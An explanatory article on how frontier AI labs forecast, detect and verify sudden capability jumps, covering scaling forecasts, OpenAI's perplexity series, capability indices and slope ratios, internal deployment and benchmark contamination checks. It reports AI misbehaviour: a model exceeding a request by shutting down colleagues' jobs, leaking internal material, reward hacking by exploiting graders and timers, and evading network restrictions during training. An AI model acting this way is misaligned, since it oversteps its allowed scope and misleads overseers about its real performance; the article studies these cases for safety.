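# How frontier AI labs prepare for sudden capability jumps, and the history of alarm among their staff

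## What a sudden capability jump is, and who handles it inside a lab

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, kept an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, out of its employees' coding tools for 24 hours. The model had done so well during training that the company wanted to check, before wide use, whether it might damage internal systems. The model's *System Card* (2026), the document in which Anthropic reports its test results and risks, describes the hold as the company's first of this kind.

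Frontier labs, the developers of the most advanced AI systems, train a model on a very large body of text and code and then find out what it can do, rather than building in its abilities one at a time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post OpenAI published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that training creates abilities that are hard to predict and that later work draws them out. A capability jump is a gain between successive models that is clearly larger than the earlier trend, or an ability that appears without anyone having predicted it. When one occurs, the lab has to work out whether the result is real, who may use the model in the meantime, and whether to carry on. Most of this happens out of public view, but since 2019 employees of several labs have at times publicly expressed alarm about it.

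### Three meanings of a jump

People use "jump" to mean a break in a measured trend, a new ability that nobody predicted, or a steady gain that reaches the point where it starts to matter. A model can show any one of these without the others.

Identifying a break in a trend requires a measure that works across several generations of models. Anthropic uses a capability index, which gives each model one score, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The slope ratio is the recent rate of improvement on the index divided by the earlier rate, so a ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic got ratios well above 1, although their size depended heavily on which earlier model it took as the turning point.

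The reading also depends on which models appear on the chart. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. That explanation no longer fits when the company's unreleased models are added. A single step and a lasting rise in pace require different preparation, and outsiders who see only released models may be unable to tell which is happening.

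An unpredicted ability may not show up on the curve. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, notes that a model can gain a new kind of skill, such as operating a computer, and still look less capable on the usual benchmarks. Pachocki's examples of unpredicted abilities come from OpenAI's own models. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples. GPT-4 could reason usefully in written steps, and OpenAI then trained for that skill, which led to the reasoning models now in use. In mathematics, the company had given its models open problems for more than a year before a new model began to solve them, and employees watched the answers arrive one after another in a Slack thread. Pachocki writes that it was far from clear beforehand at what point such abilities would appear. Outsiders can seldom check such claims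 because labs rarely publish forecasts before training.

Cybersecurity offers the clearest example of a steady gain that suddenly matters. The same improvement looked moderate on one of Anthropic's tests, but on another it turned a rare success into a routine one. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce known weaknesses in open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.67. The other test involved turning bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic made the task a formal test, without some of the browser's defences, Mythos Preview did it reliably.

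Labs try to define such points in advance. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires new safeguards or a new decision. The framework is the developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. One of Anthropic's thresholds lies roughly where AI doubles the pace of AI progress, so accelerations of 1.9 and 2.1 times fall on opposite sides of it even though they look almost the same on a chart. With Mythos Preview, by contrast, Anthropic saw a visible bend in its capability trend but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it traced the gains to human research. It was less confident in that judgement than it had been for any earlier model.

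### Why smooth progress can produce abrupt abilities

During pretraining, the first and largest training stage, a model learns to predict text and code. The main measure of progress is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) of text it has not seen. At OpenAI, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. That drop looks small compared with the difference in what the models can do.

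Part of the explanation is that gradual improvement on individual steps can take a model from useless to useful at a whole task. If a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 0.5% of its attempts. At 95% per step it will finish about 8%, and at 99% about 60%. Real models can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, so their success rates don't follow this calculation exactly.

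An average also hides where a model improved. The few lines that decide whether a proof or a software attack works make up a tiny part of any body of text, so a model can get much better at them while the average barely changes. A lab can also discover an ability months after creating it, because pretraining may leave the ability latent until somebody prompts or trains the model to use it.

A model's abilities can also change while its prediction error stays flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in prediction error between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. Pachocki himself lists this as a weakness of the measure, since written reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its prediction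 error.

### From training to release

More people can see a model as it moves from training towards public release. The following account draws on Anthropic's practice and on the Frontier Model Forum, which describes emerging habits across the industry rather than any one company's rules. Job titles and powers differ between labs.

Before training begins, research and assessment staff review the planned runs and identify those likely to produce a large jump. Some developers exempt any run below a set amount of computation. Staff also consider algorithmic improvements, because a more efficient method gets more out of the same hardware. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for such gains. During pretraining, the model is seen mainly by the researchers running it, sometimes joined by assessors who follow the same numbers. The researchers can halt or change the run. The role of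 safety staff at this stage is mostly to recommend closer monitoring, extra safeguards, or changes to the training data.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for completing tasks. This gives safety researchers their first large body of behaviour to read. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, had an older model summarise them, and assigned several researchers to review the summaries. Researchers look for reward hacking, among other things, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grader instead of doing the task. In one forecasting test, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader used and trained its forecasting model on that data. Labs also practise chain-of-thought monitoring, reading a model's written reasoning to detect unwanted behaviour. Researchers can alter the training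 in response to what safety staff find, and Anthropic says it adjusted Mythos Preview's training several times for such reasons.

During training, a lab saves snapshots, which are versions of the model from particular moments, and each test result applies to one snapshot. Anthropic ran its quick automated tests on several snapshots but gave its human experts, who need more time, an earlier one with the safeguards removed. This compromise is practical, but it leaves room for dispute over whether the tested model is the one people will use. OpenAI faced this dispute over its reasoning model o1. According to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'*, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said that OpenAI had tested near-final versions and that the later changes were too minor to need new tests. He conceded that the company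 had missed a chance to explain the difference.

Once a snapshot seems good enough, the lab's own staff start using it. Anthropic used to allow this as soon as tests run during training looked satisfactory. For the 24-hour hold, specialists in alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions), interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security tested the model, and research leadership reviewed their recommendation before allowing wider use. Security staff remain involved because they control the systems that store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a thief would want to steal.

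The lab then releases the model to outside testers or trusted partners, and after that to the public. It can stop at any of these stages. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for use in defensive work. It said its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model from general release. Leadership can therefore withhold a model for reasons that no written threshold covers.

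Many developers separate the people who assess a model from those who decide what to do about the results, so that the assessors are not under direct pressure to launch. The decision-makers can typically stop a deployment or a training run, and they formally accept whatever risk remains. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision about what a new model means for the company's published risk assessment. Decision-makers may review a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

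A board of directors is above all of them and can replace the leadership, so in principle it can stop anything. But directors learn about a model mostly from reports, and without independent checks, how well they use their power depends on what management tells them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes audit staff who would give boards independent assurance that the company is identifying and controlling its risks.

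### Use inside the company

Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff and systems use a model, often before any public release. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card appeared on 7 April. During such a period, the users include automated agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks with their own access to tools. Anthropic writes that it came to use Mythos Preview broadly, often with more access and less human interaction than earlier models had.

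Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during this internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. A researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down all similar jobs that colleagues were running. Another version posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's intent. The company admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them.

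*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three ways internal use differs from a public product: the lab may configure the model differently, give it privileged access, and use it for high-stakes work. Customers and journalists complain about faults in a public product, and the company often fixes them, but faults in internal use draw no such complaints. Most legal duties begin only with external release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that labs increasingly rely on internal models for their own research, while policymakers lack the means to see this. It suggests what companies should include in system cards and in the confidential reports that regulators receive under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice.

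By late 2026, the gap between the models staff used and those the public knew about had grown to several models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, found three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October, and that employees were already working with the most capable of them. The gap also affects estimates of how much Anthropic has sped up. In its Haiku 5.5 model card, Anthropic put its acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier pace, while METR put it at 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR's inclusion of newer, unreleased models.

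### What kinds of evidence exist

Most of the detail comes from company documents, and the companies choose what to include. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed its research-automation threshold mainly on the basis of a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer. The company wrote that its most direct evidence about the cause of the model's gains was also the hardest to substantiate publicly. Admissions in such documents deserve more trust than reassurances, since a company has little to gain by reporting that it misjudged a risk. One exception is the admission that a model is alarmingly strong, which can also serve as advertising.

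In at least one case, an outsider could compare a company's published document with the private version. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Although not false, the public statement left readers more comfortable than the private estimate warranted.

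Outside evaluations correct for some of this. METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and concluded that the company was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to take much of the verdict on trust. METR takes no payment for this work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although the labs give it model access and usage credits, and it needs an invitation to get this much access. METR has also been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, which counts in its favour. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that an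 earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied heavily on a small staff survey.

Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the newest model made them up to twelve times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

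When people sign their statements, others can hold them to their words and contradict them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a public response to METR's assessment by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The second reason may well be sincere, but it also suited a company that was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and outside readers cannot separate that concern from the company's financial interest.

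Anonymous reports can reveal information that no company would publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI employees worried about the speed of releases and lacked the time to finish tests properly. Readers can't judge from such a report how many colleagues shared the worry, or whether the sources had seen the tests themselves. Anonymous reports are more credible when documents support them or the company later confirms the substance.

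## How labs predict and detect a jump

Before a large training run, a lab's researchers can forecast the result from much smaller models. Once they have a model to test, they can compare its scores with those of its predecessors to see whether progress has departed from the earlier trend. Both methods are useful, but they work worst on abilities that no earlier model had.

### Forecasts from smaller training runs

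To forecast the results of a large training run, researchers train a series of small models by the same method, record how performance improves with more computation, and extend the curve. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts the company made this way while GPT-4 was still in training.

One concerned GPT-4's final loss, its average prediction error, on a body of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of the training data. The researchers fitted this curve to the small models:

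L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of training computation, and a, b and c are constants. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant c is the error that no amount of computation removes, since nobody can predict code or prose perfectly from what comes before. If b were −0.05, for example, using 10,000 times as much computation would shrink the first term to 63% of its original size and leave c unchanged. OpenAI's small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The company made its forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

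The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed, and OpenAI found that the pass rates of its small models roughly followed this rule, in which α and k are positive constants:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

The logarithm makes this more useful than a forecast of the plain pass rate, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. Researchers can therefore see steady progress long before a model is useful. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so they can't plot a result for a problem that a small model never solves. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the series solved at least once in a great many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its forecasts before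 training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than OpenAI had expected.

For predicting jumps, the exclusion of unsolved problems matters more than the accuracy on the rest, because a new ability would show up first on the problems that small models never solve. Trends across smaller models can also mislead. OpenAI gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge a bet by the odds at the time and not by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have got the direction wrong. OpenAI also did not publish a forecast for the simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 around the top 10%.

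OpenAI published its forecasts together with the results, so outsiders cannot verify that the forecasts came first. It also chose which of the six groups to chart. The company said it planned to register forecasts for more abilities before later training runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a reason specific to the format, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that a model places on the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the three wrong ones 28%, 22% and 20%, so it picks the right answer. A larger model gives the right answer 38% but one of the wrong ones 42%, so it gets the question wrong despite giving the right answer a higher probability than the small model did. To forecast the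 score, a lab would have to forecast how the probabilities of the wrong options change as models grow, as well as that of the right one.

All of these forecasts also assume that the large model uses the same training method as the small ones, but methods change quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six each year, although results from its three families of test models ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50. A lab can repeat its small runs whenever it adopts a new method. But if the method helps mainly at large scale, small runs will understate the gain, and the paper had too little data to test how common that is.

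### OpenAI's perplexity series

OpenAI went on measuring its models' loss on its own code, and on 22 November 2026, a date given in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), it published the results for its models since GPT-3.5. The measure is log-perplexity. For a test text of N tokens, the formula is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N)]

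Each p is the probability the model gave, based on the text so far, to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero.

OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared in its models below 0.8, and the model that began to solve open mathematical problems was at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7. He writes that he does not know what they will be and that the company may not be testing for them today.

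Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and corresponds roughly to the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.69, and 0.76 to 2.14. The typical probability (geometric mean) assigned to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 47%. Because these probabilities multiply along a text, the later model gives an average 100-token passage a probability about ten billion times higher than GPT-3.5 does.

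A lab can't use this arithmetic to predict which abilities to expect. Pachocki matched abilities to values only after he had seen both. He made one prediction, about the range from 0.68 to 0.7, but named no ability, so it would be hard to prove wrong. The link between 0.76 and the mathematics results is also weaker than it looks, because successive models differ in much more than their pretraining loss, and almost any steadily improving measure would have had some particular value when the proofs began to arrive. The series is stronger evidence that pretraining has kept improving than that a particular loss produces a particular ability.

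OpenAI's chart shows a steep acceleration in 2026. The company attributes most of it to long-running research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, but says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

### Weaknesses of the measure

Pachocki himself lists several problems. One is that nobody knows the value of the floor, the constant c in the curve above, for this code. The fall from 0.99 to 0.91 and a future fall from 0.76 to 0.68 are the same size on the chart. If the floor were 0.5, the earlier fall would have removed 16% of the avoidable error and the later one would remove 31%. If the floor were zero, the figures would be 8% and 11%. The curve will flatten as models approach the floor, and OpenAI expects smaller steps on it to accompany larger leaps in ability. If that is right, readers could mistake the flattening for a slowdown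 just as the leaps are getting larger.

Perplexity also has no direct connection to any task people care about. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind caution that a low score does not prove accuracy. A model can predict a mistake very well if the mistake is common in the text.

Comparing different companies' models is even harder. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot of company code, which other developers do not normally have. Developers also train on different data mixtures and use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If one model's tokenizer cuts a file into 250 tokens and the model's average error per token is 0.80, its total error on the file is 200. A rival model whose tokenizer cuts the same file into 200 longer tokens might average 0.96, which looks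 worse, but its total error is 192. Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the file, which is the same for every model, would remove this distortion.

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and got 0.819. This score can be compared with OpenAI's because both companies use the same tokenizer. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this access a special case, and according to PYMNTS he warned that labs' scores generally can't be compared directly.

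The tokenizer may distort OpenAI's own series as well. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and outside readers have asked whether the chart corrects for this. If it does not, and if the newer tokenizer cuts code into fewer pieces, the chart understates how good the later models are. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, has suggested more broadly that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. His concern is harder to dismiss because the amount of held-out code is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Pachocki considers it a strength of the measure that many research teams have worked hard for years to lower it. But researchers who keep choosing methods by their effect on one small test set may end up with methods that suit that test set in particular.

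The largest gap in monitoring pretraining loss is that it misses progress made after pretraining, above all in written reasoning. That progress was one of the largest changes during the long flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when the capability index published by Epoch AI, a research organisation, rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150.0 for GPT-5.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A capability index measures the model after all its training, so it picks up gains from reasoning. Building one is difficult because within a year or two the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, which can then no longer distinguish between them. The next benchmark may be so hard that older models all score zero. Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combine such tests into a single scale that covers both older and newer models. Google DeepMind funded the research.

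Their method resembles item response theory, which comes from educational testing. When students answer different but overlapping sets of questions, a statistician can estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here the models take the place of the students:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C now stands for the model's capability rather than computation, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α depends on how widely the tasks within the benchmark vary in difficulty. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%. If α is 4, a model one unit above it scores 98%.

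Software starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them until the formula matches the real scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so the researchers set both using WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Epoch's public index uses the same approach with larger numbers.

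True item response theory uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but in many cases Ho and colleagues had only the average score on each benchmark. So splitting one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would make its results count twice, even though the models had not changed.

The single scale works reasonably well, accounting for about 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It fits less well where a company has specialised. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected from their general level on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A company that improves its models' coding will therefore rise faster on an index with many coding tests than on one with few.

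The choice of S-curve also affects the distances between models. Under the formula, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88% on that benchmark. This follows from the shape of the curve, not from any observation about difficulty. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The order of the models would hardly change, but a slope could, because it depends on the spacing.

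### Finding a bend in the trend

To test whether an index could reveal a sudden acceleration, Ho and colleagues created artificial data in which the rate of progress doubled on a known date. They fitted two straight lines to the data, let the software choose where the slope changed, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. With moderate noise and all models speeding up at once, they detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection far more than the size of the acceleration did. When they raised the noise from half the usual level to four times the usual level, detection took about four times as long on average.

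The test also raised a false alarm 38% of the time, on average, on invented data with no acceleration. If a lab checked 100 periods, 20 of which contained a real acceleration, and the test caught all 20, it would also flag about 30 of the other 80. Only 20 of the roughly 50 alarms would be real, which is why Ho and colleagues recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation, not as proof.

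On real data, Ho and colleagues found that capability growth sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a ratio of 1.95, just short of their threshold of a doubling. METR had found a similar acceleration in the length of task that models can complete, and Ho and colleagues regard the two findings as consistent. The agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because a change in the tests could have produced part of the acceleration in both measures. Both combine easier, older tasks with harder, newer ones, and around the same time researchers were publishing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models particularly well.

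### Anthropic's slope ratio for Mythos Preview

Anthropic adapted Epoch's index and first reported its results with Claude Mythos Preview. Its version uses about 300 models, most from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The internal and public results have only a few tests and models in common, so Anthropic's scores do not match Epoch's published ones.

To calculate the slope ratio, Anthropic takes each of its models at its best setting and keeps only those that beat every earlier Anthropic model. It then fits two lines, as Ho and colleagues did, but chooses the breakpoint itself. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before its latest release. Depending on the breakpoint, the estimated rate of progress after it was 1.86 to 4.3 times the rate before.

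Anthropic checked the result by removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. It also recalculated the index as of each earlier release date, using the data available at the time, because every new model might look like a break on the day it appears. To estimate the error in each score, it repeated the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. It concluded that Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, but with quite large error bars.

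Much of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of hard tests. Most benchmarks in the index are below Mythos Preview's level, and a score of 97% gives little idea of how far a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. The shortage is worst after a sudden jump, when a lab most needs the measurement, because fewer tests are hard enough for the new model. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. A different but equally reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look more or less exceptional, and outsiders cannot test alternatives because most of the benchmarks are private.

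Anthropic later estimated the size of the gain by fitting one line to its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview stood 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. This estimate measures only the model's lead and doesn't predict the pace of future progress, so it doesn't depend on where an analyst places a break in the trend.

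The slope ratio does not show what caused the bend, and Anthropic investigated that separately by interviewing the researchers involved. In April 2026 the company also could not know whether the faster pace would last, and the results from later models were mixed. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were both on the old trend line. Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Opus 5 scored 162.1, both above the line. The company saw no sign of a further acceleration, though it called the picture inconclusive. The 95% range for Opus 5 was 158.0 to 167.3. At the earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, that range covers about eight months of progress, which is more than Mythos Preview's lead.

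### The effect of the breakpoint in public data

Four scores from Epoch's public index show how much depends on the breakpoint: GPT-4 at 125.8 (released on 14 March 2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0 (20 June 2024), o1-preview at 135.9 (12 September 2024) and GPT-5 at 150.0 (7 August 2025). The simplest method is to draw one straight line from GPT-4 to the breakpoint and another from the breakpoint to GPT-5.

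If the break is placed at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the index rises 4.2 points in the 464 days before it and 20.0 points in the 413 days after. If the break is placed at o1-preview, the index rises 10.1 points in the 548 days before it and 14.1 points in the 329 days after.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 17.7 | about 5.35 |
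| o1-preview | 6.7 | 15.7 | about 2.3 |

The two breakpoints are only twelve weeks apart, but the index rose by 5.9 points between them. Progress in the earlier period looks almost stagnant if those points are counted in the later period, and twice as fast if they are counted in the earlier one. The ratio is so sensitive to the choice of breakpoint because a small change in its small denominator has a large effect.

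Small changes in the scores matter for the same reason. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On the public scale, that would lower GPT-4's score by less than one point. With these figures, the break at Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a ratio of about 4.5 instead of 5.35.

Lines between end points exaggerate the problem, since a proper fit uses all the leading models in between. The starting point also matters, because GPT-4 was itself a leap, and a line that begins there starts high and climbs slowly at first. Still, progress sped up during 2024 in all of these versions, which differ only in how much. Anthropic's range of 1.86 to 4.3 is likewise good evidence that progress sped up, but poor evidence of how much. This is a problem for Anthropic because its threshold is a doubling of pace, and the range runs from just below 2 to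 far above it.

### Before training ends and afterwards

During a training run, a lab can compare the loss with its forecast. A loss well below the forecast is an early sign of an unusually strong model, if the test text has not leaked into the training data. For skills that small models show occasionally, such as solving a programming problem once in a thousand attempts, researchers can estimate how often the large model will succeed. Warnings can come early enough to be useful, as they did before Anthropic's 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview.

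The loss does not measure what reinforcement learning will add later, and labs cannot forecast a skill that every smaller model lacks. They discover such skills only if they choose the right tests. OpenAI immediately recognised the change in its models' mathematical ability because it had kept giving them problems that no model could yet solve, but a lab cannot have such a test ready for an ability it has not thought of.

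A capability index can include a model only once it is ready to be benchmarked, and the slope ratio also requires scores from that model's predecessors and preferably its successors. Anthropic points out a further delay in using the ratio to detect whether AI is speeding up AI research. Any such effect in the bend before Mythos Preview would have come from the older models that helped to build it, and Mythos Preview's own contribution would appear only in the scores of later models. The company therefore uses the index mainly to rule out such an effect, reasoning that if overall progress has not accelerated, AI cannot be accelerating it. Ruling it out also takes time, because the simulated accelerations took two to three months to detect under fairly favourable conditions. Anthropic's employees had already been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company published its first slope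 ratio.

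## How a surprising result is checked before staff may use the model

A score far above the trend may be a mistake, so a lab has to find out whether it reflects the model's real ability. The lab also has to work out what caused the gain and whether its employees can safely use the model. The cause matters because a good idea from the lab's own researchers has different consequences from AI that is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has published a detailed account of how it handled these questions for Claude Mythos Preview. It gave staff the model on 24 February 2026 and carried out many of its checks on the scores afterwards.

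### Leaked answers

Many benchmarks draw on public material, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. SWE-bench is especially exposed to this problem because its tasks involve fixing real bugs in open-source software. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.8%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder version, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%.

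Anthropic found signs of memorisation in every version it examined. In one case the model worked out and tested its own fix, but its final answer contained the exact helper functions from the official solution. To find out how much this mattered, the company had another Claude model compare each answer with the official one and estimate the probability that the model had memorised it. The comparison ignored overlaps that any competent programmer would produce. If any model's attempt at a problem looked suspicious, Anthropic dropped that problem and rescored all the models on the remaining problems.

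With the cut-off at a probability of 0.7, the filter removed between 8% and 15% of the problems, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Its lead on SWE-bench Pro had been 24.4 points, so leaked answers can explain only a small part of it. Mythos Preview also stayed ahead at every other cut-off Anthropic tried. The filter could miss a memorised solution that the model had reworded, and Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview probably did memorise some of the harder problems. But the lead is large enough that it would remain even if the filter had missed a fair number of them.

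Another way to test for memorisation is to change the questions. CharXiv Reasoning is a test made up of questions about charts in scientific papers, and Anthropic found most of the test's question-and-answer pairs in its training data. Its staff rewrote 100 questions so that the correct answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals, which suggests it was not relying on memory. Anthropic could not easily do this for MMMU-Pro, another test that uses images, and left the MMMU-Pro result out of the system card.

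A test written after the training data ends avoids the problem altogether. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March, and Mythos Preview scored 97.6% where Opus 4.6 had scored 42.3%. The answers are proofs, so Anthropic had three AI models grade them and counted the lowest mark. Two of the three were its own models, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. This is some of the cleanest evidence that the jump was real, but it came 25 days after employees had started using the model.

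Small leads deserve more suspicion than large ones. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by only 3.2 points. Anthropic also ran the test with web access and written reasoning switched off, and Mythos Preview still got 24% of the answers right. It deduced some of these, but answers leaked into its training data could account for its entire lead over Opus 4.6.

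### Cheating and faulty tests

A model can also get a high score by exploiting the test. Anthropic's software checked every transcript from its automated research tasks for cheating, refusals and technical faults, and found two kinds of cheating not previously seen in these tests. In the forecasting task, Mythos Preview used the grader's own data. In another task, where it had to make a training program run faster, it moved the real work outside the part of the program that the grader timed, so the measured time covered little more than a lookup.

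Anthropic excluded every run with a problem of this kind, and people reviewed each run that produced a top score. This review makes sense because for some tasks the company reports the best result rather than the average, so a single run in which the model cheated could set the published figure.

A model can learn to cheat from flawed training tasks, so those need checking too. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the system card, describes a search for such flaws before training starts. Staff fixed the many flaws the search found, but Anthropic knows that some got through and has not measured how many the search misses. In about 0.05% of training episodes, Mythos Preview tried to get round network restrictions to download material and skip the task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes.

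Faults in the test software can also distort a comparison. Anthropic found that a configuration bug had limited models to processing 200,000 tokens of text at once, although some could handle a million. It retested Opus 4.6 and updated the scores, but this did not change any of its earlier decisions. The company also found that it had marked some correct answers to cybersecurity problems as wrong, and that an automated grader had lowered scores on some image tests by producing badly formatted output. Faults like these lower an older model's score and so make its successor's improvement look larger than it is.

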